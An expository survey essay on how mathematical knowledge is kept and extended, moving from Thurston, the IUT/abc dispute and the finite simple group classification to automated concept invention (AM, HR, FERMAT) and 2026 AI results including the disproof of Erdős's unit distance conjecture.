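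Thurston thought the subject still had good questions, and he blamed his papers. They relied on background that only some readers had, because the field was young and nobody had standardised that background. They also contained cryptic hints, such as the remark that a certain invariant "measures the helical wobble of a foliation". He had also failed to see that, besides answers, his colleagues wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for their own theorems.

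Thurston believed that by 1994 few people understood foliations nearly as well as the specialists of the 1970s had. If he was right, mathematicians lost knowledge even though nobody had refuted a theorem and the papers were still available. Mathematicians can evidently abandon a theory, like one of Crowe's citadels, within a few years.

### Geometrization: ideas first, proofs later

Thurston next studied 3-manifolds, spaces that look like ordinary three-dimensional space near every point but may be connected differently overall. One example is a room where anyone who walks out through a wall comes back in through the opposite one, and the floor and ceiling are joined in the same way.

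A sphere has the geometry of a round ball, a doughnut's surface can be given Euclid's flat geometry, and any surface with two or more holes can be given Lobachevsky's. This pattern led Thurston to conjecture that every closed 3-manifold can be cut in a standard way into pieces that each have one of eight uniform geometries. This geometrization conjecture implies the Poincaré conjecture of 1904, that the three-dimensional sphere is the only closed 3-manifold in which every loop can shrink to a point. Two or three years later Thurston proved geometrization for Haken manifolds, which can be cut step by step into simple pieces along surfaces inside them.

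Thurston's idea went against thirty years of work in topology, and most topologists regarded Lobachevsky's hyperbolic geometry as an obscure side branch. He therefore put most of his effort into explaining how he thought. Every couple of months he mailed out the notes for his graduate course, to a list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers told him the notes were beautiful but that their seminar had just spent three weeks on the details of one section.

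At a workshop in 1980 he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. The reverse was true of other parts. Some steps should have taken two minutes, but nobody in the audience yet had the background to follow them in less than an hour.

He was also slow to publish proofs of theorems he already knew, which left others room to find their own. Some found different proofs of geometrization for Haken manifolds and developed new concepts along the way. When he published papers with the substance of his own proof, he got almost no response. He concluded that mathematicians had mainly wanted to learn his ways of thinking.

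Thurston's recollections of two episodes in his own career are not strong evidence. He was better known by the time of the second, and 3-manifolds had links to many other fields. Still, his most important theorems were in print in the field he left but not in the field that grew, so publication alone clearly did not decide the outcome.

In 1993 the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn argued against speculative mathematics and, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) recounts, used the second episode, geometrization, as an example. They complained that Thurston had given hints and never fully published the proof. Thurston wrote his essay in reply. He said that by then, published work by himself and others covered the theorem well enough for people to rely on it.

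Later events mostly support Thurston. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman released a proof of the full conjecture using Ricci flow, a process introduced by Richard Hamilton that evens out the geometry of a space roughly the way heat spreads. Thurston had predicted that the general proof would probably not extend his own.

Perelman's papers were terse, and several teams spent about three years writing out the details. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) gives a proof in Lean that follows one of the resulting books, by John Morgan and Gang Tian, so the computer-checked version also depended on people who had explained Perelman's proof.

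### What mathematicians know without a written source

As a graduate student, Thurston was surprised to find that mathematicians in his field cited theorems they had not checked line by line, that some accepted facts had no written source, and that specialists knew certain published theorems were false. When he doubted something, he could ask around until somebody produced an argument. He concluded that the knowledge was "embedded in the minds and in the social fabric" of the people working on a subject, and that the documents only supported it. In 2010 he wrote, more strongly, that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians".

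Thurston thought this was truest of geometry, where it is hard to write down how people think, and less true of algebra. But even the standard definition of the derivative leaves a lot out. He lists several ways to think of a derivative, including as a slope, a speed, the best straight-line approximation near a point, and what one sees when looking at the function under an ever stronger microscope. The differences between these start to disappear once people translate them into formal definitions. A student who learns only the formal version may not know which picture to use on a new problem.

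Thurston illustrated the community's judgement with Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed to be basically correct long before anyone could check the details. The example supports his critics at least as much, because the experts were right about the strategy but could not have found the gap in the 1993 version from the general ideas alone. Jaffe and Quinn insisted in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that the goal of a proof is a reliable written record. Both sides seem partly right, because shared understanding lets people extend a theory and a detailed record lets them find errors like the gap in Wiles's proof.

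### The abc conjecture and inter-universal Teichmüller theory

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers on inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. He presented it as a new framework for number theory that proves the abc conjecture, which dates from 1985.

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let R be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 7 + 8 = 15, R = 7 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 210, which is much larger than 15. For 5 + 27 = 32, R = 5 × 3 × 2 = 30, which is slightly smaller than 32. Exceptions like this, where R is smaller than c, need numbers with many repeated prime factors, here 27 = 3³ and 32 = 2⁵.

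Infinitely many triples have c larger than R. In 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ, for example, the middle number is a multiple of 8, so R is less than three quarters of c. The conjecture therefore compares c with R^(1+ε), and states that for every ε > 0 only finitely many triples have c > R^(1+ε) (O'Neil, 2012, *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*). In an extreme example, 2 + 3¹⁰ × 109 = 23⁵, c is 6,436,343 and R is 15,042, so c is about R^1.63.

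The conjecture has many consequences, including one for Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n at least 4 and no common factor. The distinct primes dividing aⁿ, bⁿ and cⁿ are the same as those dividing a, b and c, so R is at most abc, which is less than c³. With ε = ¼, R^(5/4) is less than c^(15/4), and therefore less than cⁿ. Every such solution would be one of the finitely many exceptions the conjecture allows. A few lines of algebra would replace most of Wiles's theory, although they would not rule out solutions among those exceptions.

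Project LANA (2026), an international group that is trying to check IUT with Lean, explains the strategy in its interim report. A triple gives an elliptic curve like the one Frey used, and the curve has a size d, which the proof has to bound. Suppose one could show, for some whole number N of at least 2 and a fairly small C, that

N × d ≤ d + C.

Subtracting d from both sides gives d ≤ C/(N − 1), which is the kind of bound required.

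To get this inequality, Mochizuki takes two copies of ordinary arithmetic and matches a quantity in one copy with its Nth power in the other. The matching preserves only part of the structure. Project LANA illustrates the idea with the integers and the polynomials whose coefficients are remainders modulo 3. In both systems every nonzero element is 1 or −1 times a product of primes, and both have infinitely many primes, so one can pair off the primes and therefore the products. This pairing preserves greatest common divisors, which depend only on multiplication, but it doesn't preserve sums, because 1 + 1 is a prime in the integers but equals −1 in the polynomials. Mochizuki claims that one can carry a calculation of d across a far more complicated link with only a small error.

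### The disputed step in Mochizuki's proof

Few people could read the papers, which are long, full of new terms and dependent on Mochizuki's earlier work. Colleagues in Kyoto wrote surveys, and from 2015 there were workshops in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford. O'Neil had argued in 2012 that it is the author's job to convince other mathematicians, and that an argument is not a proof until they are convinced. An argument can be valid before it convinces anyone, but she was right that other people could not yet use Mochizuki's.

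In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent several days discussing the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto. They concluded that it fails in the third paper, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, and that no small correction would repair it. In their view, a consistent comparison of the copies removes the factor corresponding to N, leaving the inequality d ≤ d + C, which is true of every curve and gives no bound on d.

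Mochizuki replied that they had simplified the theory by identifying objects that it has to keep distinct, and that their objection therefore did not apply to the theory itself. He was still arguing this in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* (2025), which has a section on the identification of copies.

The journal *PRIMS* accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. Mochizuki's own institute runs the journal and he was its chief editor, although he took no part in the decision. Publication changed few minds. Critics found the same gap in the printed version, and supporters still thought the critics had misread it. In 2023 a businessman, Nobuo Kawakami, offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential flaw.

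Project LANA, which Kawakami also supports, has made the disagreement more precise. Its members include Lean experts, number theorists from outside Mochizuki's circle, and Yuichiro Hoshi, who took part in the 2018 discussions on Mochizuki's side. At a February 2026 meeting in San Diego, they narrowed the problem to whether two routes through the construction give the same result after allowing for the permitted errors. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the original papers treat two calculations of a volume as "tautologically equivalent" without clearly explaining why. In July 2026 the group had still not found a proof of this step and declined to say whether the gap lies in the theory or in its own understanding.

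Mochizuki has also taken up Lean. His April 2026 progress report, *On the Formalization of IUT*, treats Lean as a way to communicate as well as to verify, and includes skeleton code for the disputed step. Project LANA welcomed the exchange but noted that the code leaves many parts unproved.

The proof probably has a gap, at least as written. A neutral team that included one of the people who had studied the theory most closely worked on a single step for well over a year and could not reconstruct it. IUT also shows the limits of Thurston's advice, since surveys and workshops did not produce a community that could use the theory independently of its author. Thurston's readers soon had theorems of their own to prove, while most number theorists had little reason to spend years on a framework whose main application was in doubt. The dispute may also have harmed anabelian geometry, the field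 IUT grew out of. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes efforts to bring that field out of IUT's shadow.

The abc conjecture may be settled without IUT. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced in early December 2026 that he and a colleague, working with Claude, had proved it and several other famous conjectures. He wrote that the key was finding "the right definition". By 8 December he had released only statements in Lean, with a placeholder in place of each proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt pointed this out but expected the proofs to follow soon.

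That confidence is understandable because Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had passed its checks only weeks before. Mochizuki also had a strong record in 2012, which is partly why so many people tried to read his papers. A complete Lean proof would establish the conjecture regardless of the author's reputation, but it would not show whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11.

### Keeping the classification of finite simple groups usable

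Mathematicians accepted the classification theorem for finite simple groups early and have struggled ever since to keep its proof in a form that people can follow. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a shape, in which combining any two or undoing any one gives another operation in the collection. The six rotations of a regular hexagon (counting the one that leaves it in place) break down into a group of two and a group of three. A simple group, such as the 60 rotations of a regular icosahedron, does not break down further.

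Simple groups are therefore a little like primes, except that the same simple groups can combine to form different groups. The six symmetries of an equilateral triangle also break down into a group of two and a group of three, but they form a different group from the hexagon's rotations because the order in which one performs them matters.

According to the classification, every finite simple group is one of the following:

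- a cyclic group of prime order, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon;
- an alternating group, which consists of the rearrangements of five or more objects that an even number of swaps can produce;
- a group of Lie type, most of which come from matrices over finite fields;
- one of 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of these families.

*FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that about a hundred mathematicians produced over several decades, in hundreds of papers and books. It is usually estimated at more than 10,000 pages. Researchers in number theory, geometry and combinatorics use the result, but very few of them have read the proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no one can personally check every result they need, so researchers rely on people they know and journals they trust.

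Mathematicians were right to trust the theorem, but its proof was incomplete. In the early 1980s, specialists announced that they had finished the classification of finite simple groups, although one large case, the quasithin groups, depended on an unpublished and unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled that gap only in 2004, with a two-volume work. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later repaired another case that had been overlooked.

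Neither repair added a group to the list. Mathematicians had searched hard for new sporadic groups and had found none since the 1970s, so the theorem had good evidence apart from its proof. A similar gap would be more worrying in a subject without such evidence.

Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon set out to write a second, more coherent proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. The series had reached ten volumes by 2023 and was still unfinished. The rewriting is urgent because many of the mathematicians who wrote the original proof have retired or died, and much of what specialists know about which arguments are reliable and which conventions an old paper assumes is not written down. The work is slow partly because it earns little of the credit given for new theorems, a kind of credit Thurston thought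 mathematicians overvalued. It is part of what Tao now calls digestion.

Nie and colleagues tested how much of this knowledge can be recovered from the written record. They had AI agents translate parts of the proof into Lean, beginning with three books. The agents had to find twelve more sources, which made up about two thirds of the 1,037 pages they consulted. The agents also found missing hypotheses, a wrong divisibility condition, and authors who used one name for different objects. Thurston had warned in 1994 that making definitions compatible would be among the hardest parts of formalising mathematics. When the agents could not resolve a problem from the sources, they referred it to people.

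The project produced complete proofs of four major theorems in about seven months. One is the odd order theorem of Walter Feit and John Thompson, which implies that any simple group with an odd number of elements is cyclic. An earlier human team took six years to formalise that theorem alone. The longest chain of dependent results in the new development has 458 steps, and Lean has checked them all.

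Most of the classification is still to be done, but the result so far suggests that a proof can remain checkable after its authors are gone. It is less clear that the code will help anyone learn the subject. The code has more than 994,000 lines, over half the size of Mathlib in 2025, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that building quickly does not by itself produce a concise library that others can reuse.

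## 1976 to 2025: programs that invent concepts and programs that solve given problems

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have written some programs that form their own mathematical concepts and others that answer questions people have already asked. Both approaches had a well-known success in 1976. By the end of 2025, the problem-solving programs had found new mathematics, while the concept-forming programs had mostly rediscovered what was already in textbooks. The main reason is probably that a computer can check a proof immediately, but nobody has found a reliable way to measure the value of a definition before people have used it.

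### AM and its rules for inventing concepts

AM, a program by Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, starts with 115 simple concepts, such as equality and the union of two sets, and about 250 rules of thumb. It represents each concept as a form with about 25 slots, most of them blank at first, for its definition, examples, generalisations, worth and so on (Lenat 1976, *AM*). AM starts without numbers and cannot prove anything.

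AM works through a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept. Each task has reasons attached and a priority from 0 to 1,000, and AM always takes the task with the highest priority. The rules that apply to that task may fill in a slot, define a new concept or add tasks to the list.

One of AM's rules was to consider weakening any condition that almost never holds. Two lists picked at random are almost never equal, so AM weakened equality. In effect, its definition made two lists equal if both were empty, or if both were non-empty and (a) their first members were equal and (b) the rest of one list equaled the rest of the other. Without (a), the condition holds exactly when two lists have the same length, so (p, q, r) counts as "equal" to (x, y, z) but not to (x, y).

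Another rule then replaced every member of a list with the symbol T, which made all lists of the same length identical. The list (T, T, T) can serve as the number 3, and joining two such lists adds the numbers. From there AM reached multiplication and divisors.

Another rule is to study the inputs that give a function its extreme values, if those values have an order. For the number of divisors, the low extreme leads to the primes and the high extreme to numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six, and 60, which has twelve. Lenat thought these numbers uninteresting, but AM's rules gave them a high priority because their definition was simple, they were the opposite of primes, and they were neither very common nor very rare. AM found a pattern in their prime factors, and Lenat worked out a small theory of them. Srinivasa Ramanujan had published the same definition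 and pattern in 1915.

AM also conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. By restricting addition to primes, it arrived at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When it also required the sum to be prime, it got the pairs of primes that differ by 2, because one of the two primes added must be 2, as in 2 + 11 = 13.

Lenat judged that about 130 of AM's 200 or so new concepts were reasonable to explore and that about two dozen were significant. The others were poor. One of them was an operation that tests whether two things are equal and inserts the answer, "True" or "False", into a third. AM also composed the operation of composition with itself, then composed the result with itself. Lenat counted two moments of insight and about forty of "stupid misdirection".

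### Why AM stalled

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in an article also titled *AM*, used the program as an example of impressive AI software whose techniques are too obscure for other researchers to build on easily. Lenat accepted many of their detailed points. For example, the thesis lists more than 240 rules, but a single block of code could account for several of them, and Lenat counted about 150 in the program.

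AM progressed from sets to numbers to primes, then got stuck. Lenat's thesis attributes this to a lack of rules for making new rules, since AM's original rules were too general for the fields it had reached. In 1984, Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* gave the same explanation, but reported that getting a program to discover new rules had been much harder than Lenat expected.

The attempt also helped them understand why AM had worked. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language built around lists, and elementary set theory translates directly into Lisp, so a small change to one of these programs, like deleting condition (a), often produced another meaningful concept. Definitions further from sets were longer, and small changes to them usually produced nonsense. If this is right, the people who designed Lisp deserve some of the credit for AM's discoveries.

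Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, rebuilt part of AM and found a similar problem in the step from lists to numbers. The rule that replaced every member with T worked only once, because it recognised only a few simple changes to lists, and a list of Ts had no structure left for it to work on. Haase also points out that AM never had a concept of number as such, only lists of Ts that Lenat named "Numbers".

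Nobody tested these explanations properly. In 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure for AI because researchers had not run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

### Graffiti and HR

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, had the narrower task of making conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. People gave it a collection of graphs and a list of quantities to calculate, and it searched for inequalities that held for every graph in the collection. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them. In a chain of four points, the six distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, with an average of about 1.7, and the largest such set has two points. Fan Chung proved this conjecture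 in 1988.

Most true inequalities are dull, so later versions of Graffiti kept a new inequality only if it gave a sharper bound than all the earlier ones for at least one stored graph. The computer could apply this filter easily, but only because people had already decided which quantities were worth calculating.

HR, which Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh described in 2000, went back to inventing concepts, using a few general rules instead of AM's hundreds. Rules of this kind can get from multiplication to primes in three steps:

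1. Start from x × z = y and require only that some z exists. This defines "x divides y".
2. Count the values of x that satisfy this. The count is the number of divisors of y.
3. Fix the count at 2. The numbers that remain are the primes.

HR chose which concepts to develop by scoring them. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues reimplemented five of its measures in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025). Novelty depends on how many other concepts have exactly the same examples, and parsimony favours concepts with few inputs. Productivity counts the concepts that the program later builds from the one being scored. Applicability is the share of known cases that are examples of the concept, and comprehensibility favours concepts that take few steps to construct.

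These measures can easily go wrong. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, the condition "n equals n" has an applicability of 1, while primality has 0.25. Comprehensibility penalizes any concept that takes many steps to reach, as most of modern mathematics does. AM's compositions of composition would score well on productivity, since each one led to the next.

HR's best-known invention is the set of numbers divisible by their own number of divisors, such as 12, which has six divisors. Mathematicians had already described these numbers in 1990, just as Ramanujan had anticipated AM.

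### From the four-colour theorem to AlphaEvolve

In the same year as Lenat's thesis, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map on which neighbouring countries must differ in colour. The question dated from 1852. In their proof, they considered the smallest map that would need five colours. For a map with V corners, E borders and F countries, counting the outside as a country, Euler's formula is V − E + F = 2. If three countries meet at every corner, this gives 6F − 2E = 12. Each border makes two countries neighbours, so a country has 2E/F neighbours on average. This is less than 6, so some country has at most five.

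The smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain a country with three neighbours. If it did, merging that country into a neighbour would give a smaller map, which could be coloured with four colours. The country could then be restored in a colour that none of its three neighbours has, so the original map would need only four colours. Ruling out a country with four neighbours takes a cleverer argument, and nobody could make one work for five. Appel and Haken instead listed well over a thousand groups of countries. They showed, largely by hand, that every map contains at least one of these groups, and a computer checked that none of them can occur in the smallest map that needs five colours.

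People supplied the question, the strategy and most of the list, and the computer did the checking. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes this checking as far beyond what people could do by hand. The proof started a long argument about whether mathematicians should accept a proof that no person can check. They eventually did, so the computer's work helped change which methods mathematicians accept, even though it contributed no new concept.

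FunSearch, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, searches for examples. One of the problems it was given concerned cap sets. A cap set is a collection of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, and no larger one exists.

People wrote a program that goes through the strings in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a forbidden triple. A language model wrote the function that sets the priorities. The computer scored each version by the size of the cap set it produced, and the model wrote variations on the best ones. For n = 8 this led to a cap set of 512 strings, up from the previous record of 496. The main question is how fast the largest cap set grows with n, and a bigger example only raises the lower bound, so Chen and Jiang overstate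 the result when they write that FunSearch solved the cap set problem.

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean and learns from the attempts that Lean accepts. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it worked on the problems outside geometry, while a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, worked on geometry. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts first translated the problems into formal language. The programs found the proofs, but AlphaProof used definitions and lemmas that people had written in Mathlib. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal results (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*).

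AlphaEvolve (2025) extended FunSearch's method from single functions to whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and treating a 4 × 4 table as four 2 × 2 blocks reduces 64 to 7 × 7 = 49. Anyone can check such a method by multiplying out the algebra, and its score is the number of multiplications. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, observe that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both depend on a direct measure of success of this kind.

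In a 2021 DeepMind project, AI came closer to creating a new definition. A neural network learned to predict a property of a knot, its signature, from several geometric measurements, which pointed to a connection that people had missed. Mathematicians then identified the measurements that mattered most, used them to define a new quantity, the natural slope, and proved a theorem relating it to the signature.

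### Why a proof is easier to score than a definition

FunSearch and AlphaProof improve by trial and error, so every attempt has to be evaluated. Cap sets are scored by size, so a set of 490 strings is better than one of 480 even though neither is a record. Proofs provide less guidance, because a single wrong step can ruin an attempt and most attempts receive no reward. But Lean can check each attempt immediately, and the result is final.

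Lean checks only whether a definition is well formed, so it accepts both "prime" and "even prime", a concept on which AM wasted time. The value of a new definition depends on the theorems that use it, and most of those do not exist yet. Algebraists took about thirty years to build a field around the property in Hilbert's theorem of 1888, and a program that learns by trial and error cannot wait that long for the result of one trial. Lenat had already noted in his thesis that people can judge a new concept's worth only in hindsight.

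The contrast is not absolute. The automatic score for theorems measures only correctness, not novelty or significance. A definition also passes a kind of test when it helps prove something people already wanted to know, as Grothendieck's definitions did with the Weil conjectures. A program rewarded only for proofs might therefore produce useful definitions, but the reward would not distinguish a concept that works once from one that a whole field could use.

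Barkeshli and colleagues suggest scoring a new concept by how much it shortens existing proofs. Suppose a phrase of 10 symbols occurs 50 times. Replacing it with a one-symbol name reduces 500 symbols to 50, plus about 11 for the definition. A computer can calculate this score, but only for proofs that somebody has already written. Bombelli's rules for the square root of −1 would have scored badly in 1572, when hardly any existing argument used such a number.

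### Programs that learn what is interesting

Tsoukalas and colleagues had a program learn how to measure interestingness instead of writing the measure by hand. Their environment, FERMAT, has automatic provers, nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures. Most of the rules are in the style of HR. A short Python program scores concepts to determine which ones FERMAT develops further.

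The researchers tested a scoring function by running FERMAT with it for 60 seconds at a time and counting how many items it found from a fixed list. The list for number theory had 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, and the list for a finite field with 27 elements had 67 items. A language model then wrote variations on the best functions, as in FunSearch, for 64 rounds. In a version called EvoAbstract, a language model also picked out useful pieces of successful functions and saved them for reuse.

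The table gives the average number of items found from three starting points. The first has only zero, the successor function (which adds 1) and equality, while the second also has basic arithmetic.

| Scoring function | Zero, successor, equality | Basic arithmetic | Field with 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
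| HR's five measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Best of 64 written by GPT-4o in one attempt | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Learning clearly helped, especially when the program started from arithmetic. Saving pieces for reuse made little difference. EvoAbstract did slightly better than FunSearch from arithmetic and worse from the other two starting points. Its four runs from arithmetic varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.5. Even 24 items are about an eighth of the number theory list.

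From the first starting point, the program got as far as addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. From arithmetic it also reached the primes, but by then it had accumulated too many other concepts to do much with the primes. In the field with 27 elements, x + x + x is always zero. The program defined this sum but never conjectured that it is zero. The best scoring functions also rated equality too highly, which filled the theories with redundant statements.

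A more basic limit is that only concepts on the list earned a reward, so a good concept that no textbook contains would have earned nothing. The experiment therefore measures how well a program can rediscover human mathematics, and it is hard to know whether the same scoring functions would be useful beyond it.

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) studied how early one can predict which results mathematicians will single out. Many files in Mathlib list their main theorems and definitions. Gangloff fitted a statistical model to features available as soon as a theorem is proved, such as the length of the proof relative to the statement and the range of fields it draws on. Given one main theorem and one ordinary theorem from the same field, the model ranked the main one higher 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding data on how often later proofs used the theorem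 did not improve the model's accuracy.

Definitions were much less predictable. The early features gave 61%, a language model acting as judge gave 55%, and later use gave 68%, so hindsight does help for definitions. These figures show how well each method predicted what Mathlib's contributors chose to highlight, which is only a rough guide to what will matter in thirty years, but they are the most direct evidence so far that definitions are harder to score early.

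Gangloff also gives counterexamples to single measures of how interesting a result is. One such measure is the length of a proof relative to its statement, but some short statements have long proofs that are only routine calculation, and Euclid proved in a few lines that there are infinitely many primes. Novelty has counterexamples too, since a dull generalisation is new and a reformulation that adds no new fact can shorten many proofs.

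Combining measures did not solve the problem either. In one test, the model had to pick a real theorem out of a group that also contained close variants written by a language model. It picked correctly in 62% of groups, but mainly because some of its features came from the preceding text in the file, which authors write to lead up to the result. Without those features it picked correctly in 33%, compared with 21% for random choice.

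Aggarwal and colleagues tried to get a program to find concepts by having it prove its own conjectures. Their system works on Euler's formula, Lakatos's example. It proposes conjectures about surfaces made of triangles and tries to prove them, and the results influence what it proposes next. The aim was to connect V − E + F with the Betti numbers, which count a surface's separate pieces, independent loops and enclosed cavities. For a sphere these are 1, 0 and 1, and 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. For the surface of a doughnut they are 1, 2 and 1, and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. Both results equal V − E + F for that surface.

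The system made the connection, and it used the Betti numbers significantly more often when its conjectures had to be provable than when they did not. Commercial language models did poorly on a similar task, although their training had covered the subject extensively. The researchers gave their system a large head start, though, by storing each surface as matrices that record which points, edges and triangles meet. Betti numbers can be calculated from the ranks of those matrices. Euler had no such matrices, and inventing them was a large part of the historical discovery.

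## May to November 2026: AI results in geometry, fluid equations and algorithms

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. According to OpenAI (2026), it was a general-purpose reasoning model that researchers were testing on a collection of Erdős problems, whereas Lenat and most of his successors had designed their programs for one kind of mathematical task. Over the next six months, AI systems also settled old questions about polynomials, fluids and algorithms. Most of the known ingredients of these results had already been published, but some of the results changed their fields much more than others.

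### Erdős's grid and sums of two squares

The conjecture is about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates this with nine points, which give 8 such pairs in a row and 12 in a three-by-three grid. A large square grid of n points gives about 2n pairs.

Erdős found that a finer grid does better. In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, moving 1 across and 8 up, or 4 across and 7 up, covers a distance of √65, because 65 = 1 + 64 = 16 + 49. Swapping the two numbers and changing their signs gives 16 such moves, so every point far enough from the edge has 16 partners at distance √65. Each pair involves two points, so a grid of n points has about 8n pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns all these distances into 1.

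The number 65 works well because of how it factorises in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers. In this system, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor from each pair gives four products, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Multiplying each product by 1, i, −1 or −i gives the 16 moves. Every further prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of moves, so 65 × 17 = 1,105 has 32. But each new prime is larger than the last and makes the moves longer, which requires a larger grid. The best balance between the number of moves and their length gives n^(1 + c/ln ln n) pairs, where c is a positive constant. The term c/ln ln n shrinks to zero as n grows.

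Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, every sufficiently large set of n points has fewer than n^(1+δ) unit-distance pairs. By 1995 he was offering $500 for a proof or disproof. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the number of these pairs is at most a constant times n^(4/3), and nobody has improved that exponent since.

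### How the counterexample works

The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems called number fields. A number field consists of the rational numbers, the roots of some polynomial, and everything arithmetic can produce from them. Its degree is the number of rational coefficients needed to write down one of its members. The numbers a + b√5, with a and b rational, form a field of degree 2. Arithmetic in this field works equally well if we replace every √5 with −√5, so 1 + √5 has two values, about 3.24 and −1.24. On a line, the numbers a + b√5, where a and b are whole numbers, come arbitrarily close together. But if we use both values of each number as coordinates, the points stay apart and form a grid in the plane.

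Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a simplified version of the model's proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The simplified proof runs roughly as follows.

1. Take a field of degree f whose members have only real values, and add i. Each member of the larger field has f complex values. Used as coordinates, they turn the field's whole numbers into a grid in 2f dimensions.
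2. Look for members of length 1, which will serve as the moves. In the Gaussian integers, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5 is one. In these fields, a number with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them.
3. Choose a prime, such as 101, that splits in the field into f pairs of mirror-image factors. In the Gaussian integers 5 has only one such pair. From each pair take k factors in all, in any mixture of the two. There are k + 1 mixtures for each pair, so there are (k + 1)^f products.
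4. Turn the products into numbers. The factors are ideals, which generalise numbers and may not correspond to any actual number in the field. Ideals fall into h classes, and dividing one ideal by another in the same class does give a number, α. Dividing α by its mirror image gives a number of length 1. Some class contains at least (k + 1)^f/h of the products, so there are at least that many moves.
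5. Take all the grid points whose coordinates are below some fixed size, using fractions with a fixed denominator so that the grid contains the moves. Then keep one complex coordinate of each point and discard the rest. No two grid points land on the same spot, and any two that differ by a move land exactly one unit apart.

The result depends on the field's discriminant, a whole number that measures how large the cells of the grid are and also limits the number of classes h. The root discriminant is the discriminant to the power 1/(2f), and r is an upper bound for it. The calculation gives at least B^f/2 pairs per point, where

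B = π(k + 1)/(18r³).

The number of points, n, is at most A^f, where A depends on k and r but not on f. If r stays the same while f grows, a large enough k makes B greater than 1. Then B^f is at least n^δ, where δ = ln B/ln A is fixed. The points therefore have at least ½n^(1+δ) unit distances, which contradicts the conjecture.

The last requirement is infinitely many fields of growing degree with the same r. In most families of fields, the root discriminant grows with the degree. Alon and colleagues consider the fields built by repeatedly adding square roots, where only the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 may divide the discriminant before i is added, and 101 must split completely. The symmetries of all these fields together form a group with 5 generators and at most 6 relations between them. By a theorem of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, a group of this type is infinite if the number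 of relations is at most a quarter of the square of the number of generators. Since 6 is less than 25/4, the group is infinite, so there are infinitely many such fields. Here r = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 = 510,510.

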